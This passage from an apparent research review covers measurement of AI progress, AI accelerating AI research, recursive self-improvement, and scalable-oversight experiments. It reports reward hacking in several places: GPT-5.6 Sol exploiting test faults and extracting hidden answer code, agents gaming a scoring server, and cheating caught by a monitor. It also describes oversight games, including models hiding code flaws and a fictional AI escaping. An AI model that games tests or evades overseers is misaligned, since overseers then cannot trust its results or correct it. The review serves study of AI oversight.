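When task length has little effect on a model's success rate, a slight improvement lets the model handle far longer tasks at the same success rate. A short doubling time for task length is therefore compatible with slow progress on any given task. Comparing doubling times across studies also requires knowing how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer.

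Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. In METR's tests, an agent takes many dependent steps and a program checks whether the result works, so one early mistake can make the whole task fail. In the survey, a person judged a written answer, and a long report can be acceptable despite a weak paragraph. The survey also combines very different occupations, which tends to flatten the curve. In about half of the job families, longer tasks did have significantly lower success rates, by up to 9.7 points for a tenfold increase in length. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve further. The screening by GPT-4 also removed work where AI was unlikely to help.

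Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments still have time to prepare for AI's effects on employment. That conclusion is reasonable for office work in general, though their data end before Claude Opus 4.5. It is less reassuring about AI research, because much of that work is programming and automatically scored experiments, which are more like METR's tasks than like most of the tasks in the survey.

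### Epoch's capabilities index

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. A statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model, much as an exam board might compare pupils who sat different exams. Harder benchmarks can then replace easier ones that models have mastered.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score on this index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rate has since been steady, with Epoch's later figure at 14 points a year for September 2024 to September 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose time horizon caused alarm in May 2026, scored close to the trend on the same index.

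The index and METR's horizons show much the same trend. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every 7 or 8 months at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

The pace changed around the time developers began training reasoning models. A new training method is a more likely cause than AI speeding up its own development, because models could do very little research in early 2024. The change is also far too small to count as compression.

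The evidence for acceleration is somewhat stronger when unreleased models are included. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and METR studied the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit one step up at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

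There is good evidence that progress has accelerated at Anthropic but little sign of this at OpenAI, so the frontier as a whole may not be accelerating. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR itself warns that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow and that the index covers easily checked tasks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly above Epoch's rate.

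Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Benchmarks can show fairly reliably that one AI model is better than another, but the size of the gap in points depends on the statistical model used. A ten-point gain at one level could be worth much more to a researcher than the same gain at another.

### Computer security and unfamiliar games

Results in individual fields are less even. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of computer-security tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models were above trend. The institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

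A few models above a trend line could mean that progress has sped up, or that one generation made a large step and the old pace will resume. Only later models can show which. AI is also likely to improve quickly at computer security, because a program can automatically check whether an attack worked and developers can train on the result.

The most abrupt recent rise in AI scores is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% at first. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

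The ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost zero to clearly over half in less than six months. On the METR curve for Claude Opus 4.5, an equal improvement in the odds of success would take about 14 doublings of the time horizon, or three and a half years at 89 days each. The comparison is loose, because the ARC-AGI-3 score combines results from many games and is not the chance of success on one task, but the rise was still several times faster than METR's trend.

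The harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and decides what it can keep in memory, may help explain the cause. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The model already had most of the ability it needed, but poor handling of its memory was holding the score down. A similar limitation may have delayed the earlier models, much as a lack of range kept aircraft from setting transatlantic records until 1919.

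### Where the measurements run out

METR's task set has been too easy for the leading models since the spring of 2026. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and even the larger set was nearly exhausted by February (METR, 2026). When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve used to estimate its horizon, which could be 20 hours or 200. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

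Marcus objects that models have exhausted METR's task set only at 50% success, which is a low standard for most work. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours. The higher standard keeps the tasks useful for only slightly longer, because two doublings of the horizon take about six months at the recent pace.

Cheating also makes models' abilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts, so a change in the scoring rule could look like a change in ability.

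Critics also doubt that success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software scores every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circle. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research to calculate that the 80% horizon in that research is 33 to 41 times shorter than the benchmarks imply. A constant gap would be compatible with the same rate of growth, but Naam thinks the gap is widening.

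*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new METR results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, which raises the limit on the task lengths it can measure but makes the human times less certain.

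The broad averages have risen smoothly, with one change of pace around 2024, while some of the skills inside them have appeared abruptly. Both can happen if the skills appear at different times. If 100 skills each took a month to appear, spread evenly over ten years, the average would rise by a steady 10 points a year. But if 30 of them depended on the same missing ability, the average would jump by 30 points when a developer supplied it. ARC-AGI-3 may be an example within one kind of task, but no broad index has yet shown such a jump.

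Public measurements cannot show whether the pace of progress has increased since the spring of 2026, because time-horizon estimates have become too uncertain and the strongest models are often unreleased. There is even less data on judgement, such as choosing which research question to pursue. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI would need this kind of judgement to direct research by itself, and nobody has measured it for long enough to establish a trend.

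## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The companies that train the strongest models have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most of these figures measure how much code AI writes, how many research tasks it finishes or how much more each researcher gets done. Whether AI progress is compressed into a short burst depends on how fast AI models improve, and that pace can stay nearly the same while these three measures rise steeply.

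### From lines of code to faster progress

A hypothetical research team works on one project at a time and takes 100 days to finish each. Its researchers spend 15 of those days writing code, 40 waiting for experiments to run, and 45 on other work, such as choosing what to test and interpreting the results. If an AI takes over 80% of the coding, the researchers spend only 3 days writing code, but they need 4 extra days to check what the AI has written.

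| | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 0% | 80% |
| Research tasks that AI finishes alone | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Researchers' work per project | 60 days | 52 days |
| Length of a project | 100 days | 92 days |

The researchers get about 15% more done per day of work, and the team finishes projects about 9% faster. If half of all AI progress comes from such projects and half from additional chips, models improve about 4% faster.

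Even if the AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, the project would still take 85 days. To finish in half the original time, the team would also have to cut its other 45 days of work to 10. Engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because human review now delays the code that AI produces.

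Counting code also exaggerates AI's contribution because people ask AI for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives this reason for guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. *My picture of the present in AI* adds that AI-written code is generally sloppier and that often nobody understands it well. These flaws matter less in research code than in most software, since many experiments are small and self-contained.

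### Anthropic's figures

Chan and colleagues report, using Anthropic's data, that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its own software in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Each engineer also merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though neither figure measures the value of the code.

Anthropic described two more direct tests in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. In one, the company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which suits AI, and engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the company's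 real training runs.

In the other test, which concerns judgement, Anthropic compared the decisions that Claude and human researchers made in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. This is some of the best evidence that AI is improving at the work that would remain after it had taken over the coding, although Anthropic designed the comparison and ran it on its own models.

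In September, Anthropic introduced an "R&D Automation Index" in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

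Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share at less than 1% in February, and Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. Both can be true, in which case almost the whole rise took five months. Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the figure of more than 90% in news reports covers all work at AL3 or above, including the 26%. Anthropic rated none of its work AL5.

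The company calculated the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the tasks. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a task counted as "led" in August would have received the same rating in February. The index also doesn't measure how much time people saved. A task may count as AL4 even if the researcher who handed it over spent the afternoon correcting the result.

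In a survey for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic's staff estimated on average that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that this had much less effect on overall progress, and estimated that the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this reasoning. In the example above, people who became four times as productive at all their work would finish the project in 55 days instead of 100, almost doubling its speed. So either experiments slow Anthropic down far more than in the example, or the reported gain does not apply to all of its employees' work. The reported gain may partly come from counting low-value tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. Redwood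 Research thinks carefully measuring the real gain would change people's forecasts on both sides.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI, though it did not rule out a smaller one. Zvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5-fold from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that month.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced on 6 September that it had succeeded. It based this judgement on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

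OpenAI's researchers quickly came to rely on agents. Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

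An agent-workday measures running time, so three of them don't necessarily equal a day's work by three people. An agent may spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or four agents may work in parallel on versions of the same idea. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

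Among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached a record in August. This measure is closer to real research output, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown, so AI cannot explain the whole increase. A smaller sign of change is that researchers now ask one another for help less often. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' help sessions for technical problems, and one team has ended its sessions to free up time for other improvements.

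OpenAI also measured whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier read the session records and judged the outcome and how often a person had intervened. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, but Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat. The readings could differ partly because researchers give better agents harder work. Grouping tasks by length corrects for this only if tasks of the same length stay equally difficult.

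More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Most of the agents' output was code, technical help and monitoring of training runs, and only a tiny fraction was high-level planning. In terms of the worked example, OpenAI's agents now do much of the 15 days of coding and some of the 45 days of other work, but people still make most of the choices.

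### Checks from outside the companies

METR ran the best-known experiment on programmers' productivity in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, they took 19% longer. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The models they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The experiment is more useful as a reason to doubt surveys like Anthropic's, because the developers misjudged their own speed.

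When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the margins of error allowed for no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR later turned to a survey, in which technical workers put their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times, but those figures are again self-reported.

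According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If AI research works the same way, most of an eightfold increase in merged code could fail to reach a finished model.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, but they fit OpenAI's finding that agents do the building and people do the planning.

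Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But they also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

More recent models still fall short in ordinary professional work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. *Our latest work* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though those two models lead its capabilities index. A model below that standard can still save a researcher a great deal of time, but someone has to find and fix its mistakes.

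### When the loop would sustain itself

None of these studies measures how strongly better AI feeds back into AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, tries to calculate this. They ask under what condition progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. The condition they give can be met without AI doing all the research.

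The loop runs from research effort to more efficient algorithms, from those to more capable models, and from the models back to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1:

r × c × s > 1

- *r* is the returns to research effort, the same ratio as in the growth models. Cunningham and his co-authors set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both been roughly tripling every year.
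- *c* is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's capabilities index.
- *s* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index.

With these values, *s* must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At exactly that level, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which is just enough to double research effort, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

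Nobody has measured *s* directly. Cunningham and his co-authors roughly estimated it by assuming that AI gave engineers no speed-up in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold speed-up by 2026. The index rose 16 points in that time, so the assumed speed-up grew by about 9% per point, which is below 15%.

They think even 9% is too high, because it relies on Anthropic's staff survey and because human labour is only one part of research effort. Using the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey instead would give between 2% and 4% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent models may have added more than earlier ones. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors say the value of each point is probably rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining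 acceleration soon.

The value of *r* is uncertain too. With *s* at 9%, the product of the three links is about 0.56. An *r* of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, would raise the product to slightly more than 1. But *r* is lower than 1, and the threshold is higher, if total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while algorithms improve at the old rate. Effort may be growing that fast, since OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

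A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably, like the nuclear reactor with a *k* below 1. If the loop's strength stayed at 0.56 and outside inputs kept growing steadily, feedback would eventually multiply the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, and the growth rate would then stop rising. So a doubling in the speed of progress doesn't show that the speed will double again.

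Even a loop above the threshold might later fall below it. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a thousand times as efficient would still cut total compute by just under half. Cunningham and his co-authors call temporary periods above the threshold "growth spurts" and consider them very likely. They expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check using little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new designs that only a long training run can test.

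An acceleration might also be confined to certain skills. The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, not at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Models could therefore improve very quickly at mathematics, programming and AI research, but much more slowly at work where success is hard to score.

The calculation leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and these make the next models better. Including this loop would bring self-sustaining acceleration closer, but the loop runs only as fast as companies can build data centres.

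### A twofold acceleration?

Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI is already speeding up AI development. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November that AI's growing contribution to its own development is changing the pace of progress. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules.

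Companies have an interest in making their models sound powerful, though calling for a slowdown seems unlikely to attract investors. More importantly, these statements are compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and his co-authors, since AI can speed up research without the acceleration sustaining itself. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, wrote in September that the gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. They cite the same calculation for this, so their assessment is not independent evidence.

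Most outside estimates earlier in the year were modest. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi.

The strongest evidence for a larger effect is METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR concluded that AI's research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Its staff had not expected this. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

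The evidence that AI assistance caused the acceleration is weaker than the evidence that progress accelerated. Anthropic was also spending much more on compute during the same months, and METR had no similar company without AI assistance to compare it with. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

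A twofold acceleration would fit two years of progress into one, which is still far from fitting years into months. But in the growth models' fast case, progress takes about eight months to double in speed and only about nine more to become ten times as fast. At the point of doubling, METR's estimate would look much the same whether the loop was about to speed progress up further or level off.

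## Experiments on whether supervision can scale with capability

If AI takes over AI research, it could also improve the ways people supervise AI. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, often with help from weaker AI. Whether supervision can keep up depends partly on how fast these methods improve compared with the systems.

### A race between capability and oversight

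Li and colleagues treat it as a race. Developers put a fixed share θ of their AI workforce on oversight research and the rest on capability research. Capability *A* follows the standard growth equation, and oversight *S* follows one of the same form:

dS/dt = c_S · S^(1−β_S) · (θkA)^(λ_S)

Here *kA* is the size of the AI workforce and c_S is a constant. The exponent λ_S measures how much extra labour helps oversight research, and β_S measures how quickly that research gets harder.

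Suppose λ is greater than β, so capability is heading for an explosion. What happens to the ratio *S/A* then depends on two differences:

- If λ_S − β_S is smaller than λ − β, the ratio falls towards zero.
- If they are equal, the ratio settles at a constant, which depends on θ.
- If λ_S − β_S is larger, the ratio grows without limit.

So the share of labour on oversight determines the final ratio only when the two differences are equal. If λ_S alone is smaller than λ − β, oversight stops at a finite level while capability rises towards infinity.

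These results apply to the long run, but over a limited range the share matters a good deal. The table shows the ratio of oversight to capability, using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the growth models' fast case and assuming the same returns to labour in oversight research. Oversight and capability start at 1, and the remaining constants are 1.

| β_S | 10% of labour, capability up 100-fold | 10%, up 10,000-fold | 50%, up 100-fold | 50%, up 10,000-fold |
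|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.50 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

In the top row, oversight eventually overtakes capability whether it gets 10% or 50% of the labour. But with 10%, it first drops below a tenth of capability, and it is still behind after capability has grown 10,000-fold. A developer could lose control while oversight is behind, even with the favourable exponents. In the bottom row, raising the share from 10% to 50% makes the ratio of oversight to capability at least seven times as high, but the ratio still falls.

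Putting a fixed share of the workforce on oversight would also delay the explosion. With λ at 1.40, a share of one half would multiply the time until the explosion by about 2.6, from a little under 17 months to about 44. Developers could prevent the explosion by raising the share as capability grows, to 47% after a tenfold rise and 85% after a thousandfold rise. Capability would then grow exponentially, but oversight could still fall behind, as it does in Li and colleagues' example of smooth growth.

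Li and colleagues only assume that *S/A* measures adequate oversight. Supervisors might only need to recognise a few dangerous behaviours, and might be able to do so however capable the system is. Alternatively, even a small shortfall might be too much. Li and colleagues recommend measuring λ_S and β_S as well as the money spent on safety. So far, experiments have mostly tested how well particular methods work on particular models.

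### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Developers train models partly by having people rate their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what might happen once they can't, using a small model in place of people. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they trained GPT-4 on those labels and compared it with a copy of GPT-4 trained on the correct answers.

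Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A strong model that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

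On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. Evidently, GPT-4 already had much of the ability that the supervision was meant to teach. The method did poorly at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train assistants.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons the real problem may be harder than their experiments. GPT-4's pretraining data included plenty of human-level work, but a superhuman model would have no superhuman examples to learn from. A future model may also be much better at imitating its supervisors' mistakes, because its training data will include so much human behaviour.

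In April 2026 AI agents worked on this problem, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

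The agents' methods transferred less well to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best worked on mathematics but worsened results on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only one method on that model, with simple scoring, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails on large models.

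The 0.97 is probably too high as well. The agents could make unlimited submissions to the scoring server, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. Some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, for instance, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model ignore its teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but had not predicted any of these tricks.

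Even so, a few days of cheap AI labour produced far better results on an oversight problem than a week of expert tuning. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that could be scored automatically, and notes that alignment research (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) often involves much "fuzzier" problems than capability research does.

### Wider gaps

A weak supervisor may manage a slightly stronger system and fail with a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games in which one AI model acts as overseer and another tries to get past it. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

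p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

*E_G* is the overseer's rating in the game and *E_H* is its opponent's. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. Each model got one rating as overseer and another as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted lines to the results and used them to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

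| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap | Whose skill rises faster with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Judge which of two models is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate looks like the best of the four methods, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. So none of the four gives people much protection at this capability gap.

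The last column is more encouraging. In three of the games, the overseer gains more from added capability than the opponent does, so oversight gets easier if both improve by the same amount. In the programming game the opponent gains more, but mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they were better at hiding it.

These results all come from simple games and from models that the researchers had instructed to be deceptive. A trend fitted to today's models may also not hold for much stronger ones.

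The success rates already account for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing, and one failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control falls below half after 14 steps. That takes more than three years if a new generation arrives every three months, but only about three months if one arrives every week.

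Compression could therefore use up the same safety margin much sooner. But each weekly step might be smaller and safer, which would make 5% too pessimistic. Engels and colleagues find that dividing a gap into more steps helps when the game favours the overseer, but that a single step is best when it clearly favours the opponent, since extra steps then only add chances to fail.

### Debate and critique

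Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who could not have worked out the answer alone judges which answer is right. They hoped that an opponent could expose a false claim more easily than the AI making it could defend it. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent.

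*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found that debate made human judges significantly more accurate and changed far more of their beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Consultancy made them more confident without making them more accurate, which is worrying because most people now use AI this way, with a single assistant explaining its own work.

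When weaker AI models judged, the effects of debate ranged from significant improvement to decline. Adding judges did not help overall. In panels of copies of the same model, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a reason for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In two pairings that met neither condition, debate had no effect, and the judge did much less checking after receiving a critique. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, so later rounds of argument used more computation for little improvement.

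Human judges limit how quickly debate can be used to supervise AI. If judging a debate takes twenty minutes, one person can judge 24 in an eight-hour day, while a laboratory with thousands of agents may need decisions on many thousands of pieces of work. Either people judge a small sample or AI judges handle most of the work, and debate is least reliable with AI judges. Replacing long debates with single critiques would save some time, but a person would still have to judge each critique.

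### AI researchers that repair AI models

The best evidence that supervisors can speed up comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. A method had to improve several benchmarks at once without clearly damaging the model's general abilities.

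On all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In comparisons on the tendency to agree with users, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people design the tests, agents search for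 promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

More surprisingly, human guidance made no difference. In 30 further runs, the agents started from a person's idea and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own. For problems of this kind, people may no longer be the bottleneck. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

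In one trial that came close to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the repaired model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Opus 4.8 was only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, less than two months of progress at the recent rate, so the trial provides little evidence about supervision across wider gaps.

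Chen and colleagues list limits that bear directly on the race:

- The agents can only work on faults that somebody has already noticed and built a test for. New faults in stronger models have no benchmark at first.
- The benchmarks are stand-ins for how a model behaves in real use, and nobody checked whether the repairs survive heavy further training on other tasks.
- Some faults may appear only when an agent has been working for days. At 30 minutes per attempt, 48 hours has room for at most 96 attempts in a row, but for a fault that takes two days to appear it has room for one.

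Because of the last point, they expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

A monitor also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Mostly, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Errors could be harder to catch on problems where progress is harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an automated researcher can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets its mistakes through. A laboratory could then produce a lot of safety research quickly and still be wrong about how safe its model is.

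### Has anyone measured the exponents?

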